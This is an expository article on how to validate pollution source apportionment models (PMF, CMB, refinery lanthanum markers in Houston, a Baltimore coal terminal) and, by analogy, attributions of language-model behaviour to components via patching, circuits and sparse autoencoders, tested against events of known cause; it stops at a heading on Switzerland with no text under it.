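# Testing attributions of model behaviour to internal components against events whose cause is known, with lessons from pollution source studies

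## How pollution sources and network components are inferred, and why a good fit does not confirm them

Source apportionment works out where pollution came from by measuring it where it ends up. For example, a monitor on a school roof collects particles, a laboratory measures how much sulfate, iron, lead and other substances they contain, and a statistical model divides the total between traffic, a steel mill, sea salt and other upwind sources. This is called a receptor model because it starts from the place that receives the pollution, while other air quality models start from the sources that emit it. Regulators use the results to decide which emissions to cut.

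Researchers who study neural networks face a similar task. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Because nobody writes down the rules by which a language model answers a question, interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards which parts of the network, or components, produced a given answer. A claim that a component causes a behaviour, or helps to cause it, is a component attribution.

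Both kinds of inference can fail because several explanations may fit the observations equally well, and the method may return a false one. Researchers can check for this by testing the method on events whose cause is known independently, such as a shutdown recorded in a factory's log or a behaviour that experimenters deliberately trained into a network.

The comparison is limited because masses of pollutants add up, whereas parts of a network can interact. If a mill puts 3 micrograms of lead into a cubic metre of air and traffic puts in 2, the monitor reads 5, and closing the mill leaves 2. Two network components may work only as a pair, so that removing either one stops the behaviour and their separate effects add up to twice the total effect. They may also substitute for each other, so that removing either one changes nothing and testing one component at a time finds no cause.

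### From a table of measurements to a list of factors

A receptor model begins with a table, X. Each row is a sample, usually an hour or a day of air, and each column is a substance. The model treats the table as a sum of factors. A factor is a group of substances that rise and fall together in the data. It has a profile, which is its chemical make-up, and a contribution to each sample, which is how much of it was present at that time. In matrix form,

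$$X = GF + E$$

where G holds the contributions, F holds the profiles and E holds whatever the factors fail to explain. For substance j in sample i this means

$$x_{ij} = \sum_k g_{ik} f_{kj} + e_{ij}$$

Suppose that on one day a steel factor has a contribution of 2 and a profile with 3 units of iron, and a soil factor has a contribution of 1 and a profile with 4 units of iron. The model predicts 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 units of iron. If the monitor measures 11, the residual is 1.

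Positive matrix factorization (PMF), the most widely used receptor model, estimates G and F together and keeps both non-negative, since a chimney cannot emit a negative amount of iron. It looks for the solution with the smallest weighted error,

$$Q = \sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{e_{ij}}{u_{ij}}\right)^2$$

where u is the uncertainty of each measurement. A residual of 2 on a measurement with an uncertainty of 1 adds 4 to Q. The same residual on a measurement with an uncertainty of 4 adds only 0.25, so unreliable readings pull less on the answer.

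The standard software comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It starts from a random guess and moves step by step towards lower Q, so it can stop at a local minimum instead of the true one. In the software's manual, *EPA Positive Matrix Factorization (PMF) 5.0 Fundamentals and User Guide*, Norris, Duvall and colleagues (2014) recommend 20 runs from different starting points while an analyst is developing a solution and 100 for the final one. The analyst also has to choose the number of factors. According to Hopke, in *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*, no unequivocal method exists for choosing the right number, and one of the usual criteria is whether the analyst can interpret the resulting factors.

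Chemical mass balance (CMB) is an older approach that takes the profiles as given, from measurements at the source or from a library of past measurements, and estimates only the contributions. Suppose two sources have profiles A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 3) over two substances. If the monitor reads (9, 5), the only solution is 2 units of A and 1 unit of B. The method's weak point is the library, because its profiles may be out of date. If plant A has switched to a different coal and its real profile is now (4, 2), the same activity produces a reading of (9, 7). An analyst who still uses the old profile gets 1.82 units of A and 1.73 of B. These estimates fit the reading perfectly, but the one for B is 73% too high. With more substances than sources, some error would remain in the fit and might warn the analyst, but an outdated profile does not always produce a noticeable error.

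With PMF, a person must then name the factors. The software returns "Factor 3" with a list of substances, and the user types in a name such as "steel production". Norris and colleagues tell users to choose the name using measured source profiles and inventories of known emissions. Factors and sources need not match one to one. Exhaust and brake wear both rise and fall with traffic, so they can end up in a single factor. A coal-fired power station can yield two factors, because its sulfur dioxide turns into sulfate particles faster in summer than in winter.

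### Two sources, three days and many answers

The main difficulty with PMF is rotational ambiguity, which means that several different sets of factors fit the same data equally well. For example, suppose the true profiles are A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 3), as before, and the activities of A and B on three days are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Now suppose we replace A with a false profile that includes a little of B, A′ = A + 0.2B = (4.2, 1.6).

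| Day | Monitor reads | Activities with A and B | Activities with A′ and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.8) |
| 2 | (9, 5) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.6) |
| 3 | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (1, 1.8) |

Both solutions reproduce every reading exactly, and all the activities in both columns are positive, so Q cannot distinguish between them. The false profile already contains some of B's pollution, so the analyst needs less of B on each day to make up the total.

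A′ is one of infinitely many such profiles, since any profile of the form A + cB fits all three days as long as c lies between −1/3 and 1/2. Across that range, the second substance's share of source A's emissions goes from zero to more than a third. In matrix terms, replacing G by GT and F by T⁻¹F, for a suitable matrix T, leaves the product GF unchanged. Hopke makes the same point with simulated mixtures of soil and basalt dust. Every sample contains some of each, so a plot of iron against silicon shows a fan of points with neither pure soil nor pure basalt at its edges. The true profiles lie somewhere between the edges of the fan and the axes, and the data alone do not show where.

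On a fourth day, plant B was logged as shut, and the monitor reads (12, 3). With the true profiles, this is 3 units of A and none of B. With A′, the only way to get (12, 3) is to add −0.6 units of B to 3 units of A′, which come to (12.6, 4.8). A plant cannot emit a negative amount, so A′ is ruled out.

The reading alone is enough to reject A′, because PMF forbids negative contributions. The log is needed to reject errors in the other direction, such as A″ = A − 0.2B = (3.8, 0.4). On the fourth day, 3 units of A″ and 0.6 units of B add up to (12, 3) with no negative contributions, and the fit is again perfect on all four days. The log rules out A″ because it records that B emitted nothing on the fourth day. That day's reading must therefore come from A alone, so it gives the proportions of A's profile directly.

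The shutdown does not determine B's profile. If B is replaced by (3, 3.5), which is B with half of A mixed in, the activities become (0.5, 1), (1.5, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 0), and all four days still fit, including the shutdown. They also fit if B is replaced by (0, 2.75), which has none of the first substance. These differences would matter to a regulator, because B is truly responsible for 12.5% of the first substance over the four days, but the solutions that fit put its share anywhere from 0 to 37.5%. Each event tests only one factor. The shutdown at B tests A's profile, so the analyst needs a day when A was shut to test B's.

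The example is simpler than a real event because it assumes exact measurements, a correct log and no third source running on day four. With noisy monitors, a contribution of −0.6 has to be distinguishable from measurement error before it counts as evidence.

Analysts can also build a shutdown into the model, as Norris and colleagues describe. If a source was inactive for a certain period, the user sets the contributions of its factor to zero for that period and checks how much Q rises. The guide recommends accepting a rise of at most 5%. This is a sensible way to narrow the range of solutions, but the zero can't then be used as evidence that the factor is right, because the analyst imposed it. An analyst who wants to both constrain the model and test it needs a separate event for each.

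### What often passes for validation

In most studies, no shutdown is available, and researchers rely on internal checks, which use only the data that went into the model. For example, Huynh, El Hayek and colleagues (2026), in *Residual metal soil contamination and associated health risks*, studied the Ringwood Mines/Landfill site in New Jersey, a former iron mining area where the Ford Motor Company dumped paint sludge in the 1960s and 1970s. The site falls under Superfund, the US federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The team measured twelve metals in 23 soil samples and ran two receptor models, PMF and UNMIX. UNMIX plots the samples as a cloud of points and looks for edges where one source contributes almost nothing.

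Under the heading "Validation of receptor models" they report the following:

- Four factors reproduced the measurements with an R² (the share of variation that a model accounts for) between 0.30 for chromium and 0.99 for lead.
- All four factors reappeared in over 95% of 100 bootstrap runs. In a bootstrap run the software draws a new data set at random from the original samples, fits the model again and matches the new factors to the old ones.
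- A displacement test found no factor swaps. In this test the software pushes each value in a profile up and down as far as it will go without raising Q beyond a set limit. A swap means that one factor can slide gradually into another along the way.
- The source contribution profiles from PMF and UNMIX had correlations of 0.86 to 0.96.

These checks are useful, and a solution that failed them would deserve little trust. The R² values show that four factors are enough to account for the lead readings but account poorly for chromium. The bootstrap shows that the factors do not depend on a few unusual samples. Displacement is the only one of the four checks that addresses rotational ambiguity directly, and the width of its intervals is informative. The absence of swaps is a weaker result. In the three-day example above, A and B never swap, yet A's content of the second substance can range from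 zero to more than a third.

Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because both models rest on the same mass balance equation and used the same 23 samples, so they share any errors that come from either. UNMIX gave no acceptable solution until the team removed chromium and manganese from the main fit. The shares can also differ widely even when the correlation is high. PMF assigns 55% of the iron to the factor the team identified as mine waste, while UNMIX assigns 87%. For vanadium, the figures are 59% and 88%.

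None of the four checks tests whether the factors are named correctly. Huynh and colleagues write that the bootstrap and displacement results confirmed the solution as "robust and valid for source interpretation", but a stable factor can still have the wrong label. The evidence for calling the lead factor paint sludge comes from outside the model. EPA documents show that lead made up over 6% of the sludge. The roadside samples had no raised lead, which makes leaded petrol an unlikely explanation, and streams and groundwater connect the dumping areas to the places with the highest readings. This argument is reasonable and probably the strongest part of the paper's source analysis. But the team chose the name because it matches the site's history, so they cannot also cite that match as a test of the name. Measuring the same twelve metals in a sample of the sludge itself would have given them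 something to compare the factor against.

Stable results can be wrong. Hemann, Brinkman and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing positive matrix factorization model fit*, refitted a receptor model to many resampled copies of a data set. According to the EPA guide, they found that estimates of a factor's contribution can vary little from run to run and still be very biased. The software has since improved. *Methods for estimating uncertainty in factor analytic solutions* (Paatero, Eberly and colleagues, 2014) describes the three error estimates in the current version, which are the bootstrap, displacement and a combination of the two. Together they aim to capture random error and rotational ambiguity. Reporting all three shows how far the solution could move, but the intervals still describe only solutions that fit the data with the chosen number of factors. They do not show whether a factor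 should be called "steel mill".

### Which quantities the data can identify at all

Given that so many solutions fit, it is worth asking whether any quantity is the same in all of them. Jin, Spada and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Identification and Consistent Estimation of Source Apportionment*, prove that one is, under certain conditions. They set aside the profiles and contributions themselves and look at each source's share of each pollutant:

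$$\phi_{kj} = \frac{\bar g_k f_{kj}}{\sum_l \bar g_l f_{lj}}$$

Here ḡ is the long-run average contribution of a factor. Using the share φ removes a simpler ambiguity, that of scale, which affects every receptor model. An analyst can double all the numbers in a factor's profile and halve its contributions without changing the fit, so the size of a contribution means nothing by itself. Contributions from the same factor can be compared between Monday and Tuesday, but contributions from different factors cannot be compared with each other. The share φ stays the same under any such rescaling, and it is usually what a regulator wants to know.

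Rescaling is easy to deal with, but for mixtures such as A′ the theorem requires two conditions. First, the contributions must behave consistently over time, meaning that a long enough record covers their full range (regular daily or seasonal cycles are allowed). Second, each source must sometimes dominate, so that a long record contains samples arbitrarily close to pure emissions from that source. Earlier geometric methods needed samples in which every other source was completely absent, which is rare in real air. If both conditions hold, any two solutions that satisfy them give the same shares, apart from the order of the factors.

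The proof is geometric. Dividing each sample by its total leaves only the proportions of the substances, which can be plotted as a point. Because every sample is a mixture of the sources, the points fall inside a shape whose corners are the profiles of the individual sources. With enough nearly pure samples, the corners of the cloud of points converge on the corners of that shape.

The four-day example shows how much depends on the second condition. The two extreme points in that data are day four, which is pure A, and day three, a mixture of one unit of A and two of B. A method that takes the extreme points as pure sources will treat day three as pure B. It will then attribute 37.5% of the first substance to B, three times the true figure, while fitting the data exactly. Four days are far too few for the theorem to apply, but a ten-year record would give a similar error if A never stopped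 running.

Jin and colleagues applied the method to 2,025 days of particle measurements from Summit Station in Greenland and tried to check the condition there. Each of the six sources supplied more than 80% of the estimated mixture in 0.1% to 0.8% of the samples. This is only partly reassuring, because they calculated the percentages from the corners they had estimated, and the same samples would still look nearly pure if the real corners lay further out. With five sources, the method split lead between two natural dust sources, and with six it put lead and nickel in a separate source. The team chose six partly because the ranking of sources was more stable and partly because it separated human from natural pollution more clearly, so that separation cannot count as evidence for the method.

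For comparison, the team also fitted ordinary least-squares factorization in the same paper, with and without a small penalty on large values. The two sets of results differed by far more than the bootstrap uncertainty of either. In this case, a narrow bootstrap interval reflected the algorithm's consistency rather than its accuracy.

In November 2025 members of the same group applied the method in Baltimore. *Source apportionment of air pollution burden using geometric non-negative matrix factorization* (Jin, Salmerón and colleagues, 2025) analysed 451,946 one-minute records from four sites in Curtis Bay, a neighbourhood next to an open-air coal terminal. The sensors measured gases, black carbon (soot) and particles of different sizes, but no other chemistry. The analysis produced three factors: one with most of the fine and coarse particles, one with nearly all of the largest particles,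 and one with nearly all of the carbon monoxide and about 70% of the nitrogen oxides and black carbon. The theory makes the factors' shares identifiable in principle, but some remained very uncertain. For example, the fine-and-coarse factor accounted for 70% of particles between 2.5 and 10 micrometres, with a standard error of 31 percentage points.

Jin and colleagues could also compare their factors with an event. On 3 February 2023 a bulldozer was stuck on a coal pile at the terminal from 11:30 am to 2:45 pm. They compared those hours with the same hours on the days before and after. Both particle factors rose, while the gas factor, which they attribute to traffic, showed no statistically significant change. At the monitor 330 metres from the centre of the terminal, particles between 2.5 and 10 micrometres averaged 121 micrograms per cubic metre during the incident and 19 on the neighbouring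 days. At a monitor 1.2 kilometres away the difference was much smaller.

The result supports the link to the terminal and is stronger evidence than the New Jersey study could offer. It does not show how much of the neighbourhood's dust comes from coal. Any large release of dust nearby would raise a factor that consists mainly of dust, whoever released it. The incident shows that the terminal can produce pollution of this kind, but one afternoon of data from two working monitors cannot show whether the same factor also includes dust from roads and other industry on an ordinary day.

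### Components, patching, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of a word, and the next layer takes these as input. A component can be any part of the model to which somebody attributes behaviour. The smallest is a neuron, a single number in one of the lists. A researcher might find a neuron that is high on French text and low on everything else. An attention head copies information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers also attribute behaviour to sets of weights and to learned features, which are patterns spread over many neurons.

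Finding that a neuron is highly active on French text is an observation, like finding that iron and manganese rise together at a monitor. Activation patching goes further by intervening in the network. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, saves a component's activity from one run, inserts it into the other and measures how the output changes. For example, the inputs could be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", with the output scored by the network's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". Suppose the score is +4 on the first sentence and −4 on the second. The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence with the activity of one attention head taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the score rises from −4 to +2, replacing that head's activity has moved the output 6 of the 8 points towards "Paris".

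This is an experiment, which receptor modellers can almost never perform on a city's air, and it gives better evidence of cause than a good fit does. But the head might only pass on information that other components retrieved, so the result does not show that the head stores the fact about Paris. Both sentences also call for the name of a city, so components that prepare the network to produce a city name behave alike in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. The size of the effect can also mislead when components substitute for one another. If two heads can each produce "Paris" on their own, disabling either one leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher who disables heads one by one may conclude that neither matters.

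A circuit is a set of components and connections thought to carry out one behaviour. For example, if a text begins "Ana Ruiz met a friend" and later repeats "Ana", many language models will continue with "Ruiz". Two attention heads in different layers can produce this behaviour. The earlier head adds information about the previous word to each word, so "Ruiz" is marked as coming after "Ana". When "Ana" appears again, the later head responds to that mark and copies "Ruiz" to the output. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how well the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. This measure is called faithfulness. Like a good fit in a receptor model, a high faithfulness score shows that the proposed components are sufficient, but a different set might score just as well.

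A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations accurately while using as few features as possible for each piece of text. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the SAE has learned a feature for French with the pattern (1, 0, 1) and one for food with the pattern (0, 1, 1). If a French recipe produces the activations (2, 1, 3), the SAE rewrites them as two units of French and one of food.

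An SAE's decomposition closely resembles X = GF + E. The patterns correspond to profiles and the amounts to contributions, and in most SAEs the amounts cannot be negative. However, the patterns can contain negative numbers, and there are usually many more features than neurons, so SAEs rely largely on the preference for few active features to narrow the possible solutions, as PMF relies on non-negativity. People also name the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is active, or have another language model do it.

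The same ambiguity arises here. The activations (2, 1, 3) are also the sum of one unit of French and one unit of a combined feature for French food, with the pattern (1, 1, 2). This description is just as accurate and uses just as many features. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a text without French. A recipe in English gives (0, 1, 1), which the combined feature can match only with a negative amount of French, so the recipe serves the same purpose as the day when plant B was shut. In a real network, with thousands of neurons and features, nobody has a list of the true features to check against, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial data in which they planted the features themselves.

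### Knowing the cause and knowing the location

Two types of event can serve as tests. In a planted event, the experimenters introduce the cause, for example by releasing a tracer gas from a chimney or training a network to behave in a certain way. In a documented event, the cause arises without them, and somebody records it independently of the method under test. Examples are the shutdown in plant B's log and the stuck bulldozer in Baltimore. For a network, it might be a training change that altered the model's behaviour and that the developers noted at the time.

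Experimenters can repeat planted events and control the size and timing of the cause. But a planted cause may be easier to find than a natural one, for example because it is unusually strong or isolated. Documented events are closer to the conditions in which people use these methods, but the record may be incomplete, and other things may have happened at the same time.

Knowing what caused a neural network's behaviour does not reveal which of its components produce it. Suppose researchers train a language model on thousands of conversations that praise one brand of tea, and the model starts to recommend that brand. They know the cause because they wrote the conversations. But training made small changes to a great many weights at once, so they do not know which neurons or attention heads now carry the preference. If an interpretability method points to a particular head, they have no known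 answer to compare it with. They can check only whether the method leads an analyst to the tea conversations.

The gap is much smaller in pollution studies. The source that a receptor model is used to identify is usually a plant, a road or a fire, and a record that the plant was running is a record of the source itself. For a network, researchers have to create a known location deliberately. They can write the weights by hand so that certain components perform a certain calculation, or restrict training so that it changes only chosen weights. These networks are often small or artificial, and a method that succeeds on them may not work on ordinary networks.

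It also matters whether analysts commit to an answer before they learn the true cause, as they do in a blind test. Otherwise, an analyst who expects a particular cause can, in good faith, adjust the number of factors, the choice of sentences for patching or the name of a feature until that cause appears. In Baltimore, Jin and colleagues estimated their factors from the pollutant data alone, but residents' concerns about the coal terminal had shaped the study from the start, and the team interpreted the factors with the terminal and the bulldozer incident in mind.

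## Houston: refinery emissions checked against the plants' own incident reports

Houston, Texas, has a much longer list of known incidents than the single stuck bulldozer in Baltimore, because the state requires refineries and chemical plants to report breakdowns, start-ups and shutdowns that release more pollution than their permits allow. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality publishes these reports online. Refineries emit certain metals in unusual proportions, so researchers can look for refinery dust in air samples and then check whether a plant reported an incident at the time.

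### Why refinery dust contains lanthanum

Catalytic cracking breaks the large molecules of heavy oil into the smaller ones that make up petrol. In a fluidized-bed catalytic cracking unit, hot oil vapour flows through a fine catalyst powder that speeds up the reaction. The powder contains a zeolite, a porous mineral made mostly of aluminium, silicon and oxygen. Manufacturers add lanthanum and other lanthanoids, a group of rare-earth metals, to keep the zeolite from breaking down in the heat. *Catalytic Pyrolysis of Post-Consumer Polypropylene over a Regenerated FCC Catalyst* gives a lanthanum content of 2.64% by weight for one used catalyst. Wear and repeated heating had also left that catalyst full of particles smaller than 20 micrometres, small enough for exhaust gas to carry away.

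Refineries filter this exhaust. According to the University of Houston's *'Refinery Dust' Reveals Clues About Local Polluters, UH Research Team Says*, the filters let some dust through in normal operation and don't help in an accidental release. An accident should therefore cause a burst of lanthanum downwind.

Soil also contains lanthanum, so the amount alone does not identify a refinery. The ratio of lanthanum to cerium, another lanthanoid, is more informative. Das, McEwen and colleagues (2023) note in *Respirable Metals, Bacteria, and Fungi during a Saharan–Sahelian Dust Event in Houston* that this ratio is about 0.5 in the earth's crust and in Saharan dust. *Sources and Level of Rare Earth Element Contamination of Atmospheric Dust* puts it at 1.0 or more for catalytic crackers. This second paper, on dust in Nigeria, also shows that the two ranges overlap in practice. Average ratios near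 traffic and industry were below 1.0, but a few of the highest individual values were above it.

The ratio of lanthanum to cerium in an air sample depends on how much of each kind of dust is present. Suppose soil puts 1 nanogram of lanthanum and 2 of cerium into a cubic metre of air, and a refinery adds 2 of lanthanum and 1 of cerium. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 3/3, or 1. If a dust storm increases the soil dust tenfold, the same refinery release gives a ratio of 12/21, or 0.57, and an analyst could easily miss it.

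Das and colleagues took nine daily samples in Houston in August 2018, while dust from North Africa was passing over. Particle levels rose from 45 to 116 micrograms per cubic metre, but the lanthanum–cerium ratio stayed between 0.51 and 0.67, and the team concluded that most of the lanthanum came from soil and desert dust. An analyst who measured only the amount of lanthanum might have attributed it to a refinery.

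Location can also help identify the source. *Industrial Particulate Pollution and Historical Land Use Contribute Metals of Concern* reports that in Utah, lanthanum's share of the dust was highest in the traps closest to the oil refineries. If the lanthanum had come from soil, aluminium and the other rare earths would have followed the same pattern, but they did not.

### One reported release, followed for 50 kilometres

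The first Houston test started from an incident that a refinery had already reported. In *Tracking Petroleum Refinery Emission Events Using Lanthanum And Lanthanides As Elemental Markers*, Kulkarni, Fraser and Chellam first analysed six fresh samples of the catalyst and one spent sample. Several of the rare earths dissolved completely only when the team added hydrofluoric acid, which breaks down aluminium–silicon minerals. This showed that the metals were part of the catalyst's zeolite, so catalyst particles should carry them.

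The team then measured the same metals in fine particles (smaller than 2.5 micrometres) from four monitoring stations around Houston. During the incident, the estimated contribution from cracking units was 33 to 106 times its level in routine operation. They traced the plume to a site about 50 kilometres downwind of the refinery that had reported the release.

A regional haze made the test harder by raising fine particle levels across the whole area on the same days. The lanthanoids made it possible to distinguish the refinery's particles from the haze, whereas anyone who looked only at total particles could have blamed the refinery for pollution it did not cause.

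This is good evidence that the metals can reveal a large release from a cracking unit. It is weaker evidence of how well the method works when nobody knows of a release, because Kulkarni and colleagues knew which incident they were looking for and roughly where the plume should have gone. One incident also cannot show how often the method gives false alarms.

The figures of 33 and 106 also need care because they are ratios to a background that may be tiny. A rise from 0.01 to 1 microgram per cubic metre is a hundredfold increase, but on a day with 30 micrograms of fine particles it would be about 3% of the total.

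### A month of samples compared with the incident reports

The later study, *Insights into PM10 sources in Houston, Texas* (Bozlaker, Buzcu-Güven and colleagues, 2013), started from air samples. The researchers collected 114 samples of PM10 (particles smaller than 10 micrometres) over one month and measured 42 elements in each. A sample covered only 3 or 6 hours, whereas the government samples that some of the same researchers had relied on earlier averaged the air over a few weeks, according to the University of Houston.

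A brief release can nearly disappear in a long sample. *Breakdowns in Air Quality*, a report by the advocacy group Environment Texas, describes a refinery east of Houston that released 76,000 pounds of particles in 45 minutes in January 2012 after an operator's mistake. The refinery's permit allowed 34.8 pounds an hour. If a plume lasts 45 minutes at a monitor, a 3-hour sample dilutes it by a factor of 4, a 6-hour sample by 8 and a full-day sample by 32.

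Bozlaker and colleagues used PMF and their own reading of the marker elements to identify five sources, which accounted for 73% of the PM10 mass. Direct emissions from cracking units contributed a negligible amount on average. But 35 of the samples had raised levels of lanthanoids in the proportions expected from cracking catalyst, and the team classed these as affected by short releases. Thirty-one of them coincided with an incident that a plant had reported.

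The two findings about cracking units are compatible. If catalyst dust had added 1 microgram per cubic metre to each of the 35 samples and nothing to the other 79, the average over all the samples would be 0.3 micrograms. That is 0.6% of the PM10 in air with 50 micrograms per cubic metre.

The team picked out the 35 samples by their lanthanoid levels and ratios, which an analyst can read directly from the laboratory results without a receptor model. The 31 matches with incident reports therefore mainly test the chemical marker. They provide much less evidence about whether PMF divided the particles correctly among the five sources, and none about sources such as soil or traffic, for which no plant files a report.

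### How many matches would chance produce?

How strongly a match rate of 31 out of 35, or 89%, supports the lanthanoid marker depends on how common the reports were. Suppose the marker were useless and the 35 samples were in effect a random selection. If 30% of all the samples overlapped with a report, about 10 or 11 of the 35 would match. If 85% overlapped, about 30 would match, close to the 31 that Bozlaker and colleagues found.

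| Share of samples that overlap with a report | Matches expected by chance in 35 | Probability of 31 or more by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.5 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 50% | 17.5 | about 1 in 580,000 |
| 70% | 24.5 | 0.9% |
| 85% | 29.8 | 38% |
| 95% | 33.3 | 97% |

The study's abstract gives neither this share nor the rule for counting a match, so the 31 matches can't be placed in any one row of the table. Figures from another year suggest that the share could have been high. Plants in the Houston-Galveston area reported 1,727 emission events, about five a day, in the last 11 months of 2003, according to *Variable Industrial VOC Emissions and their Impact on Ozone Formation* by Allen, Murphy and colleagues. Of the 711 events that involved a group of highly reactive gases, about a quarter ended within an hour, half lasted between an hour and a day, and the rest lasted longer.

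If events start at random at that rate and each lasts six hours, 92% of 6-hour samples and 86% of 3-hour samples will overlap at least one. An analyst who accepted any report from any plant in the region would then expect about as many matches by chance as Bozlaker and colleagues found. If only one report in ten counted, for instance because the refinery had to be upwind of the monitor, the overlap would fall to 23% and 18%, and the same 31 matches would be overwhelming evidence.

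The probabilities in the table also treat the 35 samples as independent, which they probably were not. One release can affect several 3-hour samples in a row, and one long report can cover all of them. Suppose the 35 samples came from only seven releases, and reports covered each release entirely or not at all. With 70% coverage, chance would produce six or seven matches out of seven about a third of the time, compared with the 0.9% given in the table.

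Checking the other 79 samples against the reports would settle much of this. If 24 of them (30%) also overlapped with a report, the 89% rate among the flagged samples would be clearly higher, but if 70 did, the rate would be 89% in both groups and the matches would be worthless as evidence. To account for the clustering, researchers could shift the incident log forward one day at a time and recount the matches at each position. If the true alignment gave far more matches than the others, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But a one-month record allows only about 30 positions, so even the best possible result would have roughly a 3% probability of arising by chance.

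### When the reports are wrong

The chance calculation assumes that the reports are correct, but Bozlaker and colleagues treated the four unmatched samples as a sign that plants do not report every release of particles. They also found that roughly half of the reports listed only gases, and suggested that some of those incidents released particles too.

Both suggestions are plausible. A power cut at a refinery can upset several units at once, and an operator might report the gas sent to the flare but not the dust from the cracking unit. But a report that lists only gases may also describe a leak unrelated to catalyst dust, which would make the match a coincidence. If the reports behind the 31 matches were typical, only about 15 matches involved a report that mentioned particles. For the rest, the reports confirm that something went wrong at a plant, but not that the plant released what the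 monitor detected.

An unreported release is also only one of several explanations for the four unmatched samples:

- The marker may have given a false alarm, for example because of an error in the laboratory or an unusual mixture of other dusts.
- The release may have been too small to report. In early 2003, as Allen and colleagues explain, Texas lowered the reporting threshold in the Houston area from 5,000 pounds to 100 pounds for most compounds, but smaller releases still need no report.
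- The release may have been legal. Li, Konisky and Zirogiannis (2019), in *Racial, ethnic, and income disparities in air pollution*, quote the state's definition of an emissions event, which covers only unauthorized emissions. A cracking unit that stays within its permit can still put enough catalyst into the air for a sensitive instrument to detect.
- The times may be wrong. Dust takes time to reach a monitor, and a plant may misjudge when a release began.

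The last problem is common for leaks. In *Accident Prone* (2012), the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, examined three years of the Texas reports. Refineries often discovered leaks weeks after they started, and some descriptions of causes were too cryptic to show what had happened. Plants almost never measure these releases. They estimate them with standard formulas, and the group argues that the results can be too low by a factor of ten or more. The group was campaigning for stricter rules, but its criticism of the formulas rests on field measurements. For example, a 2011 study at a Shell refinery and chemical plant measured emissions from tanks and wastewater treatment at 31 to 132 times the predicted amounts.

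Researchers in Houston had questioned the plants' figures long before this. Henry, Spiegelman and colleagues (1997), in *Reported emissions of organic gases are not consistent with observations*, applied a receptor model to 2,541 hourly measurements of organic gases near the Houston Ship Channel, a large petrochemical complex. They compared the results with the companies' reported annual emissions, which, like the incident reports, are compiled by the plants themselves. Three of the model's industrial sources peaked in particular wind directions, so they had to be close to the monitor.

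The team could match only the smallest of the three sources to a plant. It peaked when the wind came from the direction of a Bayer chemical plant, and it was rich in xylenes, which made up 51% of that plant's reported emissions. The largest source peaked when the wind came from the direction of a refinery about a kilometre away, but its chemistry did not look like a refinery's, and the refinery had listed 83% of its emissions as unidentified compounds. The third contained an unusual amount of ethylbenzene, and no company in that direction had reported a large source of it. The biggest reported emitter nearby, another refinery, hardly showed up in the measurements.

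Henry and colleagues concluded that the reported emissions were wrong. They acknowledged that a critic could blame their method instead, but replied that it had correctly found the small Bayer plant. This defence is weak, because one success out of three would not normally count in a method's favour. No result can count against the method if every mismatch is blamed on the reported emissions while matches are taken as confirmation.

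Their better argument compares the reported emissions with measured concentrations. After they subtracted an estimate for vehicles, the total concentration of organic gases was highest with winds from 160 to 170 degrees, roughly south-southeast. The reported emissions were concentrated at 130 to 140 degrees, where the measurements showed a dip. This comparison does not use the receptor model, so a misnamed factor could not have produced the discrepancy.

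The four unmatched samples in the PM10 study need similar support from outside the model, such as a wind record that points to a refinery or a smoke reading from the cracking unit's stack. Without it, they could reflect errors in the marker or gaps in the reports. In *Trace elemental analysis of airborne particulate matter*, Danadurai, Chellam and colleagues used more than 150 PM10 samples from Houston to identify and track one release. They recommend continuous independent monitoring to supplement the companies' reports. This would also give researchers a better record for testing their methods.

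### Releases that no sample caught

Of the 35 flagged samples, 31 had a matching incident report. This match rate does not measure how often a reported release led to a flagged sample, which could be low even when the match rate is high. The match rate would be the same whether cracking units had 100 releases in a month and the marker detected 31, or had 31 releases and the marker detected them all.

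A monitor can miss a release even if the method is sound. A monitor east of a refinery will not detect a release while the wind blows from the east, and dust from a tall stack can pass overhead. A fair count would include only incidents in which a cracking unit released particles, the wind blew towards the monitor and the monitor was collecting a sample. If lanthanoid levels did not rise during many such incidents, that would be strong evidence against the marker, stronger than the four unmatched samples, because a plant has little reason to report a release that never happened.

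### Timing and size

Even a perfect set of matches would be little evidence of how much of Houston's dust comes from cracking units. If an analyst multiplied every estimate of the cracking units' contribution by ten, the same samples would stand out and the same 31 would match.

To convert a lanthanum reading into an amount of catalyst dust, the analyst has to know how much lanthanum the catalyst contains. At 2.64%, one nanogram of lanthanum implies about 38 nanograms of catalyst. But refineries use different catalysts, and the paper that gives the 2.64% figure also cites a range of 2.16% to 3.65% for rare-earth oxides in used catalysts from Brazil. If lanthanum made up the same share of the rare earths in all of them, the same reading could correspond to amounts of dust that differ by a factor of 1.7.

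The increases of 33 to 106 times in the earlier study avoid this problem as long as the catalyst stayed the same, because any error in its lanthanum content cancels when the analyst divides the contribution during the incident by the background contribution. The error remains in the absolute contribution. The incident reports cannot provide a correct value for that contribution, because they estimate only the pounds that left the plant, and the share that reaches a monitor depends on the wind, the distance and the height of the release.

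The matches are also stronger evidence for a type of source than for a particular plant, because many refineries have cracking units. The University of Houston team said it aimed to estimate their overall effect rather than single out refineries. To link a match to one plant, an analyst would need to show that the wind was blowing from the plant that filed the report.

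## Switzerland: a fireworks night used to choose between models

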